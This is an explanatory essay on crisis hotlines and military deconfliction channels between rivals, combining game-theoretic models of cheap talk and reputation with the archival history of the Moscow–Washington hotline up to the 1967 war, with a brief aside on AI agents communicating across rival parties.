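# Crisis hotlines and deconfliction channels between parties that distrust each other

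## What crisis channels are and how they differ

A crisis channel is a communication line that rivals set up in advance to prevent or contain a clash neither wants. The best known is the line between Washington and Moscow, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which messages between President Kennedy and Premier Khrushchev had sometimes taken many hours to arrive. *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (Walker and Facini, 2022) lists five channels between the United States and Russia, five between the United States and China and five between India and Pakistan, though some have lapsed and at least one may never have come into service. In November 2025, the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, said that he and China's defence minister had agreed on new military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate any problems that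 arise", according to the military journal The Watch.

The parties to these lines mostly do not believe each other, yet they act on what they hear over them. When Russia sent its air force into Syria in 2015, the US defense secretary, Ash Carter, concluded that his Russian counterpart had misled him about the purpose of the operation, and he later said so in public. At about the same time, the two defence ministries opened a round-the-clock line between their officers to keep their aircraft apart, which was still running when *Collision Avoidance* (Weiss and Ng, 2019) came out. *US Air Commander Wary of Working with Russians in Syria* (Sisk, 2016) reports that a year into this arrangement, the American air commander for the region, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, told a reporter, "I'm not going to tell you that I trust them." He was answering a question about a new ceasefire deal with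 Moscow, not about the line. Distrust of Russian promises coexisted with daily dealings with Russian officers, and the puzzle is why the two can be kept separate, and how far.

### Three types of channel

Officials and journalists call almost any crisis channel a hotline. This loose usage hides differences that directly affect whether recipients believe the messages, so a stricter definition is useful.

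A hotline, in the strict sense, connects political leaders, or senior commanders who speak for them. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* limits the term to lines between heads of state. An incidents agreement is a set of rules of conduct for forces that meet, including signals, a reporting channel and a regular review of violations. A deconfliction line is a working-level channel on which forces in the same area exchange positions and plans to avoid hitting each other.

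| | Hotline | Incidents agreement | Deconfliction line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Leaders, or senior commanders who speak for them | Ships and aircrews by signal; naval attachés after an incident; delegations at the review | Duty officers at operations centres |
| About what | An emergency that could lead to war | How ships and aircraft behave near each other | Positions, flight plans, places to avoid |
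| How fast | Minutes to send, longer to translate and answer | Immediate for signals, days for advance notices, a year between reviews | Real time, though one problem may take several calls |
| With what authority | Can commit the state | Applies rules the governments have already signed | Covers the officer's own operations, not policy |
| Example | Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | US–Russia line over Syria, 2015 |

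Crisis channels differ in how quickly they need to work. For the first Moscow–Washington hotline, the two governments chose teleprinters over telephones because a call would have made the leaders depend on hurried interpreting, while text gave them time to read and think before replying. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created the link, Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each sender controlled the exact wording and the receiver did the translating. Over Syria, two jets could collide long before anyone finished a translation. The negotiators therefore wrote flight rules meant to make conversation between cockpits unnecessary, with a line on the ground as a backup for talking in real time, according to Inside Defense's *US, Russia sign Syrian airspace agreement*.

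Channels also differ in how much authority their users have, which is easier to overlook. A duty officer can say where his own aircraft will be this afternoon, and can usually make sure they are there, but he can't say what his president intends. The president can, but only once the matter has reached him. In some systems, even senior officers lack the authority to speak. According to Pacific Forum, a policy institute that works on Asian security, China's senior commanders may not talk to foreign militaries in a crisis until civilian party leaders have approved what they will say. If that is right, improving the telephone equipment in Beijing would change very little.

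The types also differ in when they are used. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Miller distinguishes crisis management, which is what Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted their link for, from crisis prevention, the purpose of most lines between militaries. These lower-level lines are meant to let navies settle a minor incident between ships before it reaches their countries' leaders. Miller counts the Incidents at Sea Agreement among these preventive measures. Under the agreement, as the Federation of American Scientists summarises it, the two navies give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, pass information on incidents through the naval attachés in each capital, and meet once a year to review how it is working.

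Real arrangements mix the types. The 2015 memorandum on Syria included rules of conduct for aircrews as well as a communications line, so it was partly an incidents agreement. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow opened in 1988, fit none of the columns well because their staffs exchange the notifications that arms control treaties require, on equipment similar to the hotline's but separate from it.

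### Narrow, protected, credible

People who explain why these channels survive tend to run three properties together. A channel can have any one of them without the others.

A channel is narrow if the parties restrict it to a few subjects on which a misunderstanding would hurt both. Harrigian described such a channel in 2017, when diplomats were discussing "de-escalation zones" in Syria and reporters asked whether his officers raised them with the Russians. He said they did not. "We just talk de-confliction in our operations," he explained in *US Increases Contacts With Russia to Avoid Conflict Over Syria* (2017). Narrowness also has a political use, because a broader deal is much harder to sign while criticizing the other party's policy. In *U.S., Russia Sign Memorandum on Air Safety in Syria*, Ferdinando quotes the Pentagon's press secretary insisting that the memorandum involved no sharing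 of intelligence or targets and no support for Russian policy, which he called counterproductive in the same briefing.

The 1963 hotline is narrow in another way, because it limits only when leaders may use it. Its memorandum reserves the link for "time of emergency" but lists no subjects, and the American working paper that led to it had argued against specifying every situation in advance. In an emergency, a leader can write anything, including a threat, and leaders have done so.

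A channel is protected if the parties keep it separate from bargaining, propaganda and punishment, so that it stays open and nobody misuses it when relations get worse. Confidentiality helps keep bargaining and propaganda out. Weiss and Ng report that both sides agreed to keep the substance of their Syria talks private. The 1972 naval agreement took only two nine-day sessions to negotiate, and Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this to naval staffs having a practical discussion away from political attention.

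It is harder to keep governments from suspending a channel as punishment, so protection is probably best thought of as a matter of degree. Hanging up is an easy and visible way to show anger, and few governments have entirely resisted doing it. North Korea has repeatedly stopped answering the South's calls when tensions rose. Russia announced several times that it was suspending the Syria arrangement, though according to Weiss and Ng, nobody had actually shut the line as of 2019. On the American side, the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review under the 1972 agreement in the spring of 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and during a run of incidents in the Barents Sea, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022).

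A channel is credible if the receiver believes its messages enough to change what he does. This is a fairly low bar, and it doesn't require him to trust the sender in general. General Joseph Votel, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, made roughly this distinction in 2018. His officers were in daily contact with the Russians to keep aircraft apart, which evidently did not require trust, but he said in remarks carried by Good Morning America that anything beyond that would first need "some level of trust".

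A hotline can work perfectly and still carry messages that the receiver doesn't believe. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to tell President Johnson that Johnson's information about Israel halting its attacks in Syria was "not borne out". A believable message may also get no answer, because the person who receives it has no permission to reply or because nobody picks up. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, complained that hotlines to China had rung "endlessly in empty rooms". These failures need different remedies, since better evidence might help a receiver who doubts the message but not an officer who is waiting for instructions.

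### Coordination messages and reassurance messages

What a channel can carry credibly depends heavily on what kind of message it is.

A coordination message helps both sides avoid a clash that neither wants. For example, an officer might call his counterpart on the other side to say that two of his aircraft will fly up the east bank of a river at 20,000 feet between two and three o'clock. If he lies about the route, he endangers his own crews, and the other side will see the lie on radar within the hour. His counterpart can therefore find the call useful even if he distrusts the officer in general.

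A reassurance message denies hostile intent. For example, a government might move warships towards a coast where its rival has an ally, and tell the rival that the ships are not there to attack. The United States sent a message of roughly this kind over the hotline in 1967, about its fleet in the Mediterranean. The recipient learns little from the words alone, because a government planning an attack would want to send the same ones. The recipient has to look for other evidence, such as what the ships do next or what the sender would lose if caught lying.

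The distinction is not strict. A flight plan coordinates but also reassures a little, and the recipient can't safely believe it if the sender wants a collision or is using the announced flight as cover for another. Coordination is also risky for the sender, because a rival can use an accurate flight plan to target the aircraft. American officers in Syria seem to have managed this risk by limiting what they shared. Weiss and Ng describe them as conveying just enough to keep Russian personnel out of the wrong place at the wrong time.

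Still, each type of channel carries mostly one of the two kinds of message. Deconfliction lines carry coordination messages nearly all day. Leaders more often use a hotline to explain themselves, and *Maritime Hotlines in East Asia* (RSIS, 2014) gives "clarifying intentions" as the main purpose of such links. Coordination between officers is the easier problem, so success on a line between air operations centres is weak evidence that a line between presidents will work.

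The same distinction applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps with little human direction. Agents belonging to rival companies or states could get in each other's way, on a computer network or in shared airspace, faster than the people responsible for them can confer. This has led to the idea of an AI-to-AI crisis channel, in which agents send and read the messages at both ends. (A line on which officials of two governments discuss accidents involving AI is an ordinary crisis channel.) An agent reporting which files it is about to change is sending something close to a flight plan, but an agent declaring that it means no harm has the same difficulty as the government with the warships, and perhaps a worse one, since the receiver may know very little about what the agent is or who controls it.

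### How to tell whether a channel works

Claims that a channel "works" can mean at least four things, and they are not equally easy to establish.

The weakest evidence that a channel works is that the parties use it. In a 2017 Reuters report carried by VOA, American officials said the line between the two air operations centres for Syria was carrying 10 to 12 calls a day. Those calls were real use, but some traffic is only testing. Operators have tested the Moscow–Washington hotline every day since 1963, beginning with a typing exercise about a quick brown fox, and those messages show only that the equipment works. Silence doesn't necessarily mean a channel has failed, since an emergency line should be quiet most of the time.

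The second test is whether the receiver believes the message. Evidence for this has to come from the receiver's side, such as internal papers or what he tells his own colleagues. Praise from the people who ran the line is weaker evidence. The third test is whether behaviour changes, for example whether a pilot takes another route or a navy gives up a dangerous habit. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents with the Soviet fleet were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. That is evidence of a change in behaviour, though a fall over more than a decade could have several causes.

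The fourth test is whether the channel prevented a clash that would otherwise have happened. Nobody can observe this directly. Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, examined the question in *Call Me, Maybe* and remained highly uncertain. Records of hotline use are sparse, and governments decide which ones to release. Better relations between two states could lead them both to set up a line and to settle their disputes peacefully, without the line causing the peace. The bias can also run the other way, because leaders use hotlines in the worst crises, so a useful line may be associated with dangerous confrontations. Even the promising cases are poorly documented. In December 1984 a stray Soviet missile seemed to be heading for Hamburg before it came down in Finland, and Moscow reportedly used the hotline to explain the mistake. Founders Pledge thinks the call may have averted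 a crisis, but concedes that there is little historical evidence to check the story against.

Working-level lines give researchers more data than hotlines between leaders. At the pace the officials reported in 2017, the Syria line would have carried about 4,000 calls in a year, enough in principle to compare dangerous encounters when the officers were and were not talking. There have been only a handful of serious crises in the Moscow–Washington hotline's sixty years, each with different leaders and stakes.

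## When theory says a distrusted party can be believed

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and gives the receiver no way to check it on arrival. Most of what rivals tell each other over a crisis channel fits this description, at least for the first few minutes. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think a sensible enemy should not ignore it all, because the listener acts on what he hears and his actions can hurt the speaker. A speaker who would suffer from the listener's mistake has a selfish reason to prevent it.

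The first example is a job interview. A firm has one demanding post and one easy one, and the candidate, Sally, knows her own ability while the firm does not. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong post, she tells the firm the truth and the firm can believe her. But if the demanding post pays better and the firm can't easily monitor her work, she wants that post whatever her ability. She will then claim high ability in either case, and the firm learns nothing from the claim. The firm can believe her in the first version because she wants it to know her ability whether it is high or low, not because she is more honest.

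### How much the interests must overlap

Rivals usually fall somewhere between those two cases. Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled this middle ground in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model a sender knows a number, a receiver acts on the sender's report of it, and the sender wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver would choose. In every equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that neither party would gain by abandoning alone, the sender reports only a range that contains the number. The receiver does better on average when the two parties want more similar things. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum* to the paper, found errors in the original proof and supplied a correct one, so the theorem still holds.

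Suppose a naval officer knows how long his exercise will occupy a stretch of sea, anywhere from 0 to 100 hours, with every length equally likely. Another navy wants to stay away for exactly that long, but he wants it to stay away 10 hours longer. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between how long the other navy stays away and how long that side wants it to. An exact figure from the officer can't be credible, because the other navy would expect him to add 10 hours and would subtract them, so he would add 10 more, and so on without end.

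A rough answer can be credible. Suppose an officer can call his exercise "short" (under 30 hours) or "long" (over 30), and the other navy then stays away for 15 hours or 65 hours respectively. He wants it to stay away 10 hours longer than his exercise lasts. If the exercise lasts 20 hours, he wants 30 hours. "Short" gets him 15 hours too few and "long" gets him 35 too many, so he truthfully says "short". If the exercise lasts 50 hours, he truthfully says "long". If he wanted only 5 extra hours, his messages could credibly distinguish three ranges instead of two. If he wanted 25 or more, no message about the exercise would carry any information.

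Overlapping interests make informative talk possible, but they don't guarantee it. Farrell and Rabin point out that if the listener ignores everything, the speaker may as well talk nonsense, and if the speaker talks nonsense, the listener is right to ignore him. Theorists call this babbling, and it is an equilibrium of every cheap-talk game, even one between friends. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people who share a language often get stuck in this equilibrium, because listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Rivals with little contact may not share enough language to do this, which is one reason to agree on a code of signals in advance.

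### Why "I will fly north" is believable

Two hostile aircraft have to pass the same mountain, and neither crew can see the other. Each can go north or south. If both choose the same side, they collide and each receives a payoff of −100.

| | Other flies north | Other flies south |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker flies north | −100, −100 | 0, 0 |
| Speaker flies south | 0, 0 | −100, −100 |

One officer calls the other and says, "I will fly north." Farrell and Rabin give two tests for a statement like this. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. The officer's statement passes both tests. If he meant to fly south, he wouldn't want the other crew to expect him in the north, because they would then fly south too. If they believe him and fly south, north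 is his only safe route.

This reasoning doesn't require goodwill. Suppose the officer counts the loss of the enemy's aircraft as a gain of 60. A collision still leaves him 40 worse off, so he tells the truth. He would lie only if he valued destroying the other aircraft more than keeping his own.

The result depends heavily on what else the speaker can do. If he has a missile battery south of the mountain, he may want the other crew to go south wherever he is flying himself. "I will fly north" then fails the self-signalling test, and the listener is in the same position as the firm whose candidate always claims high ability. The listener therefore has to judge whether the speaker could mount an ambush, and radar or reconnaissance can sometimes help with this.

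Even without an ambush, talk works less well if both sides want the same route. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, shows that even a small conflict of interest prevents complete coordination. Suppose two ships meet at a pair of narrow lanes, where passing through the better lane is worth 2 and passing through the other is worth 1. If both enter the same lane, both turn back and get nothing. When the captains choose without talking, and neither has a claim to priority, they end up in separate lanes about 44 percent of the time. One round of simultaneous announcements raises that to about 62 percent. Most of the remaining failures start with both captains announcing the better lane.

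Farrell and Rabin suggest that where it is unclear who has the last word, a rigid convention may serve the parties better than discussion. A rule that northbound traffic takes the eastern lane, for example, leaves nothing to argue about. Written rules of conduct therefore have an advantage over a telephone line for frequent, similar encounters. Talk is better suited to situations that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

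Rivals may also want to coordinate without telling each other much. Farrell and Rabin note that a mediator can collect information from both sides and pass on only part of it, which is often impossible in direct talk. For example, a neutral controller could take both flight plans and reply only when they conflict. The two sides would have to find a controller they both trusted, which may be harder than opening a direct line.

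### Aumann's objection

Robert Aumann, a game theorist, argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that passing the self-committing test is not enough to make a message credible. His game has the structure of a stag hunt, in which two hunters catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch rabbits alone.

Farrell and Rabin's payoffs for hunters in a stag hunt also fit a military standoff. If both forces stand down, each gets 9. If both stay on alert, each gets 7. If only one stands down, it gets 0 and the other gets 8. Before choosing, one commander says, "I am going to stand down." If his rival believes him and stands down, the commander does best by keeping his word, since 9 is more than 8. But even if he plans to stay on alert regardless, he wants his rival to stand down, because he then gets 8 instead of 7. He therefore wants to make the same statement whatever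 he plans, and Aumann concluded that it conveys no information about what he will do.

The listener has good reason to be careful, because standing down is his better choice only if he is more than seven-eighths sure that the commander will stand down too. The objection doesn't apply to the flight plan, since an officer going south loses if the other crew expects him in the north. It does apply to a proposal for mutual restraint, even though both sides would prefer that to any other outcome.

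Joseph Farrell replied in 1988 that the objection's strength depends on when the speaker chooses his move. As Charness (2000) recounts in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Farrell thought the objection compelling if the speaker chooses before he speaks, but found the case less clear if he speaks first and decides afterwards. A speaker who has announced that he will stand down, and expects his rival to believe him, has a reason to do it. Charness adds that both views are internally consistent and that the outcome depends on what the players expect of each other. In his experiment, messages worked far better when they came before the decision. Farrell and Rabin take Aumann's argument seriously but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to bring the hunters to the stag. In one of the models Charness discusses, even a slight dislike of lying could be enough.

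These replies give some hope for talks about mutual restraint, where both governments may be undecided. They don't help with a surprise attack, because a government planning one has decided before it calls, and Farrell conceded the point for cases where the decision comes first.

### An accident or an attack?

The hardest case for a crisis channel is a reassurance message that arrives after something alarming has happened. Suppose a missile from a rival's territory lands near a base, and the rival calls to say it was an accident. Before the call, the receiver puts the chance that this is the start of an attack at 0.1. Compared with making the right choice, he loses 10 if he responds when there was no attack, and 100 if he holds back and a real attack catches him unready.

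Holding back has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and responding has an expected loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the receiver responds. More generally, if p is the chance of an attack, he responds when 100p is greater than 10(1 − p), which means when p exceeds 1/11, or about 0.091. His estimate of 0.1 is just above that threshold, and the call doesn't change it because an attacker would say the same thing.

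The rival could send evidence with the call that an attacker could produce only half the time, such as the missile's flight data or a view of bombers sitting unfuelled on their runways. Out of 100 incidents like this one, 10 are attacks and 90 are accidents. If an innocent government can always produce the evidence, it appears in 5 of the attacks and all 90 accidents, so when the receiver sees it, the chance of an attack is 5/95, or about 0.053. Holding back now has an expected loss of 5.3, against 9.5 for responding, so the receiver holds back.

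This evidence is modest, and it works because the receiver was already close to the threshold. It changes his decision only if his starting estimate lies between 1/11 and 1/6. Below that range he would have held back anyway, and above it he responds despite the evidence. A worse crisis raises his starting estimate, so the evidence has to be stronger. If he starts at 0.3, perhaps because the missile fell during a war between the two sides' allies, he will hold back only on seeing something that an attacker could produce less than about 23 percent of the time.

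Economists have also studied messages that the sender can't fake. Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) gives the example of a pianist, who can prove a minimum level of skill by playing but can't prove that she is no better, since she may be playing badly on purpose. Similarly, a government can show a rival the forces it has, but it has a far harder time showing that it has no others.

Sobel's survey explains that the truth tends to come out without pressure if everybody ranks the possible facts in the same order and nobody can lie. The party with the best news reveals it, then the party with the next best does the same, and soon silence looks like bad news. In a missile crisis, however, an innocent government may stay silent to hide a weakness in its radar or the range of a new weapon. Silence is then weaker evidence of guilt, and the receiver can't safely treat it as a confession. *Strategic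 Communication with Lying Costs* studies the intermediate case, where a sender can lie but faces some penalty for it.

A gesture that requires sacrifice can supply similar evidence. Trager (2024), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, explains the usual logic for threats, which is that a state without real resolve might refuse to make the sacrifice a threat requires. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), applies a version of this to reassurance. For Kydd, trusting a rival means believing that it would rather cooperate than exploit cooperation. A government can earn that belief by making a concession that would be too dangerous for an exploiter to make, which may include pulling forces back from a border but not just saying that they are there for training.

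### What the next call is worth

So far we have considered each message separately, but officers on a deconfliction line expect to need it again tomorrow, so the sender has something to lose by lying. In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), a party whose motives are uncertain becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information.

In a simple model, the channel is worth v to the sender in each period, and a lie would bring him a one-time gain of g. The receiver detects the lie with probability q and, if he does, stops listening for good. The sender weights each future period by δ, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when he is more patient.

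From the next period on, the channel is worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on to the sender, which adds up to δv/(1 − δ). Lying puts this sum at risk with probability q, so the expected loss is qδv/(1 − δ). Honesty pays when

g ≤ qδv/(1 − δ).

Checking a single lie is enough, because if one lie brings the sender no net gain, a series of lies won't either. With q = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and v = 2, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2/0.1 = 9, so the sender will tell a lie worth 50 but not one worth 5.

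Narrowness mainly lowers g, because officers who may discuss only flight paths have few chances to tell a lie worth 50. It could also lower v, since a channel with fewer uses is worth less. The best subjects are therefore those that both sides need and neither can exploit. Review raises q, because two delegations comparing radar tracks afterwards will catch some lies that nobody noticed at the time. Protecting the line from unrelated disputes raises δ. A sender who thinks politicians may cut the line next month has less reason to preserve its reputation.

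The table changes one condition of the example at a time.

| Condition | Largest lie the sender won't tell |
|---|---|
| Original example | 9 |
| Review raises the chance of detection to 0.8 | 14.4 |
| Politicians have a 10 percent chance each period of cutting the line for unrelated reasons | 4.3 |
| The receiver stops listening for only five periods after a detected lie | 3.7 |
| The receiver wrongly closes the channel after 5 percent of honest messages | 5.6 |

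On these numbers, a fairly small risk of political interference makes the lie worth 5 profitable. Mistaken accusations also do damage, because an honest sender who expects to lose the channel anyway gains less from honesty. A review that only looked for violations could therefore make things worse, so it also has to clear people whose aircraft changed course because of the weather.

The threat of closure keeps the sender honest, so he has no reason to tell the truth on a line that stays open whatever anyone says on it. The parties therefore need to protect the line from quarrels about other subjects while still punishing lies told on it. But the receiver needs the line too, and may forgive a lie rather than close it. The receiver could instead keep the line open but check every message for a while, though this would burden both sides. Any such penalty also assumes that the liar can't return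 under a new name, which is a safe assumption about states but perhaps not about AI agents.

The inequality is hard to satisfy when one party is planning a surprise attack. The attacker gains a great deal from lying, because the lie may decide the opening battle. A higher chance of detection afterwards does not deter him, because the attack itself will expose the lie. He also places no value on future use of the channel, because he expects war to end it. In the original example, a sender would need a δ of about 0.98 to resist a lie worth 50, whereas a government about to start a war has, for this purpose, a δ close to zero.

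A long record of honest messages gives only limited protection against deception. Sobel's 1985 paper also identifies situations in which a sender gains by exploiting a good reputation. In models of this kind, according to a paper on secret intelligence by Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), the sender typically builds trust before exploiting it. An enemy might send 1,000 accurate flight plans so that the receiver believes the next one, and each accurate message makes the eventual lie more valuable. The receiver can reduce the danger by never letting his safety depend on a single unchecked message, although this makes the channel less useful to him.

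### A liar by character or by incentive

All the calculations so far treat the channel separately from the rest of the relationship, but whether a receiver should do so is disputed. Suppose a government lies in public about why it has sent troops abroad, and the next morning one of its officers phones in a flight plan. The receiver can draw two different lessons from the lie.

Someone who catches a government lying may conclude that it lies when it has something to gain. He probably believed that already, so he learns little from the lie. When an officer of that government sends him a flight plan, he can still ask what the officer would gain by falsifying it. If a false plan would only lead to a collision, he believes the officer. On this view, a lie is evidence that the government had an incentive to lie, and a narrow channel can stay credible because the government has no such incentive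 there.

Or he may conclude that the lie reveals what kind of government he is dealing with. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, treat reputation this way, as other players' beliefs about something hidden in a player's preferences. A public lie might show that the government has no scruples about lying, cares little about the future, or is more hostile than it had seemed. Any of these conclusions would affect how he judges its messages on every channel it uses.

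How much damage this does depends on the channel. Suppose scruples make lying less attractive by an amount c, so that honesty is the better choice when g ≤ c + qδv/(1 − δ). With the original numbers, a government resists a lie worth 12 only if c is at least 3. If its behaviour elsewhere shows that c is zero, the receiver should stop believing it when 12 is at stake but can still believe it when 5 is at stake, because the incentives alone are then enough to keep it honest. Losing a reputation for scruples therefore destroys trust only in channels that depended on scruples, which is a reason to expect a deconfliction line to remain credible after public speeches no longer are.

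The other two inferences are harder to confine to public statements. A government that cares little about the future has a low δ on every channel, including the narrow line. A more hostile government is more likely to attack, and if the public lie raises the receiver's estimate of that likelihood from 0.1 to 0.3, the evidence that would have calmed him over the missile no longer does. He might even wonder whether the officer would welcome a collision. The incentive view therefore needs some independent sign that the rival still wants to keep its own aircraft safe.

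Anne Sartori's theory of diplomacy is probably the best-known argument that a lie in one dispute damages a state's credibility in others. In *The Might of the Pen* (Sartori, 2002), states meet repeatedly in different situations and face no direct penalty for what they say. Reputations for honesty make honest communication possible, and a state caught bluffing is less able to communicate in the near future. However, the theory concerns threats and claims of resolve, where bluffing is always tempting, so a state caught bluffing about a border would not necessarily lose credibility when it reports the position of its ships. On her *Research & Publications* page, Sartori warns of typographical errors in the article's mathematics and refers readers to the appendix of her book.

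In a study of government debt, *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, Cole and Kehoe (1997) consider a country that can save as much as it needs however it has treated its creditors. Its relationship with bankers brings only temporary benefits, and the threat of losing them can't support borrowing. But if the country has many relationships based on trust, default may also damage one whose benefits last, and that threat can support a large amount of debt.

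The argument favours linking crisis channels. Suppose two governments have three channels like the one in the example, and a lie detected on any of them ends all three. Each government will then resist lies worth up to 27, rather than 9, so linking makes governments more honest on each channel as long as no lie is worth more than 27. But a government will tell a lie worth 50, and its discovery will end the deconfliction line as well as the channel that carried the lie. Keeping the channels separate deters fewer lies but leaves some channels working after a serious betrayal. That seems a good trade for rivals who expect to deceive each other about important matters, but not for partners who mostly don't.

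There is only indirect historical evidence on whether reputations carry over from one issue to another. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) finds that a country's past behaviour is closely connected to whether others later start disputes with it, and that the effect extends beyond the original dispute. The article covers reputations for resolve, meaning willingness to risk war, and reports some limits on how far they carry across issue areas. These findings are consistent with a lie in one channel damaging trust in some other channels without discrediting them all.

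Adding subjects to a channel can make talk more credible, so the narrowest channel may not always be the best. Sobel's survey describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a speaker exaggerates every item if asked about each one separately, but can credibly rank them. For example, an officer who would overstate the danger in any single zone might still be believable when he says the eastern zone is more dangerous than the western. The result holds only under restrictive conditions, including that the items are similar and independent of one another.

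### What the models leave open

A government can't use these models to determine which equilibrium it is in. Babbling is always possible, and attempts to rule it out by logic have had mixed success. Farrell proposed discarding any equilibrium in which some senders could gain by making a new statement that only they would want to make. Sobel notes in his survey that this test eliminates every equilibrium in some of the standard examples, including ones in which rough but honest communication seems the natural outcome. Whether two rivals listen to each other may depend on habit and on how the first few calls went.

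The quantities in the inequality are also hard to measure. An air force can estimate how often its radar would expose a false flight plan, but it can only guess how much the other side values the line or how far ahead its leaders are thinking. Even a moderate error matters. If the true δ is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the limit in the example falls from 9 to 4, and the sender will tell a lie worth 5 that the receiver expected it to resist.

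Farrell and Rabin also remark that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory predicts. In one bargaining experiment they cite, people who could talk beforehand reached better outcomes than purely self-interested players could in theory. Farrell and Rabin take this as a sign that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie. If many officers are like that, character matters more than the incentive view allows, and the receiver can learn more from a lie told elsewhere. How much more depends on who told it, since a duty officer who has been accurate for two years may have had no part in his president's speech.

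## What the archives show about the Moscow–Washington hotline

The idea of a hotline predates the Cuban missile crisis, which led the two governments to set one up. In 1958 Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear bargaining, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, suggested a direct line to American officials. Two years later Gorkin raised the idea with Khrushchev and Kennedy, who were both interested. The United States formally proposed a line in April 1962, but the talks stalled until after the crisis that October (Simon and Simon, 2017, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*).

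During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive, decode, translate and interpret a 3,000-word letter in which Khrushchev offered a settlement. They had barely prepared an answer when a second, more aggressive letter arrived, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*. Washington renewed its proposal for a hotline in December 1962. Moscow accepted the following April, which Miller says American officials had not expected. The two governments signed their memorandum in June 1963 and opened the line on 30 August.

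Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, think that Kennedy and Khrushchev needed to trust each other's messages as well as receive them faster. Khrushchev had falsely promised to put no missiles in Cuba, so Kennedy had reason to doubt anything he heard through the same diplomats. If this is right, the hotline was partly an attempt to open a new channel after deception had discredited the ordinary ones. The evidence comes mainly from private government papers, since in public officials talked more about delay and misunderstanding.

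The designers built the hotline so that neither side would have to trust the other's technology. Both terminals used cipher machines from a Norwegian firm, loaded with tapes of random characters that operators used only once. Each government produced its own tapes, and its embassy delivered copies to the terminal in the other capital. A telephone link would have been harder to encrypt, and sharing voice encryption might have revealed secret methods. Hurried interpreting could also have caused trouble, and leaders might have lost their tempers or phrased something badly.

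The hotline's cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Accidents cut the cable several times, once when a Finnish farmer ploughed it up with a bulldozer. Daily tests gave the operators a chance to find a break before a leader needed the line. Satellite circuits came into service in 1978, fax machines in the mid-1980s and e-mail in 2008.

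The hotline probably would not survive a nuclear war, although Schelling thought leaders would need some such link to stop one. Miller cites a Harvard group's 1983 warning that the hotline might not outlast "any but the most limited nuclear exchange", and a similar judgement by the strategist Desmond Ball in 1991.

### June 1967

American officials sent a message over the hotline when Kennedy was assassinated, but the leaders first corresponded on it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Simon and Simon count 19 messages between President Johnson and Premier Kosygin in six days. American officials also used it to resend a telegram from Secretary of State Dean Rusk while they waited for Johnson to arrive. The Soviet messages averaged 99 words in Russian and the American ones 167 in English.

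Neither leader used the hotline in the three weeks before the war. On 12 May Soviet leaders told Egypt, falsely, that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt moved its army into Sinai, expelled the United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israel, which considered this an act of war. Johnson and Kosygin exchanged letters on 27 and 28 May through ordinary diplomatic channels, and Kosygin never answered Johnson's appeal for parallel action. Simon and Simon think the silence fits some historians' view that Moscow wanted a confrontation. But Johnson didn't use the hotline either, so the silence is weak evidence about Soviet intentions.

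Israel attacked at about 9:45 a.m. Moscow time on 5 June, and Kosygin sent his first message at 3:45 p.m. He wrote that the great powers had a duty to stop the fighting and asked Johnson to restrain Israel. The message arrived at the Pentagon because the White House had no terminal. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered a temporary connection to the White House that day. Kosygin asked several times whether Johnson himself was at the other end.

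Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet officials had drafted this message before the war, as a diversion to gain time for Arab armies that Moscow expected to win. Kosygin had inspected the machine beforehand and said he might need it soon. His text mentioned fighting only between Israel and Egypt, though Syria and Jordan had been in the war for hours. The message could also have waited a few hours, and it did not respond to the concrete steps Rusk had proposed that morning.

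This evidence is circumstantial, and the two authors acknowledge that Moscow may not have known about the other fronts. In their 2020 article, Simon and Simon instead interpret the same message as the start of a more trusting exchange, and report that Kosygin and his colleagues approached the machine with "burning urgency". Both readings rest on the same short text, so its wording can't settle what Kosygin intended.

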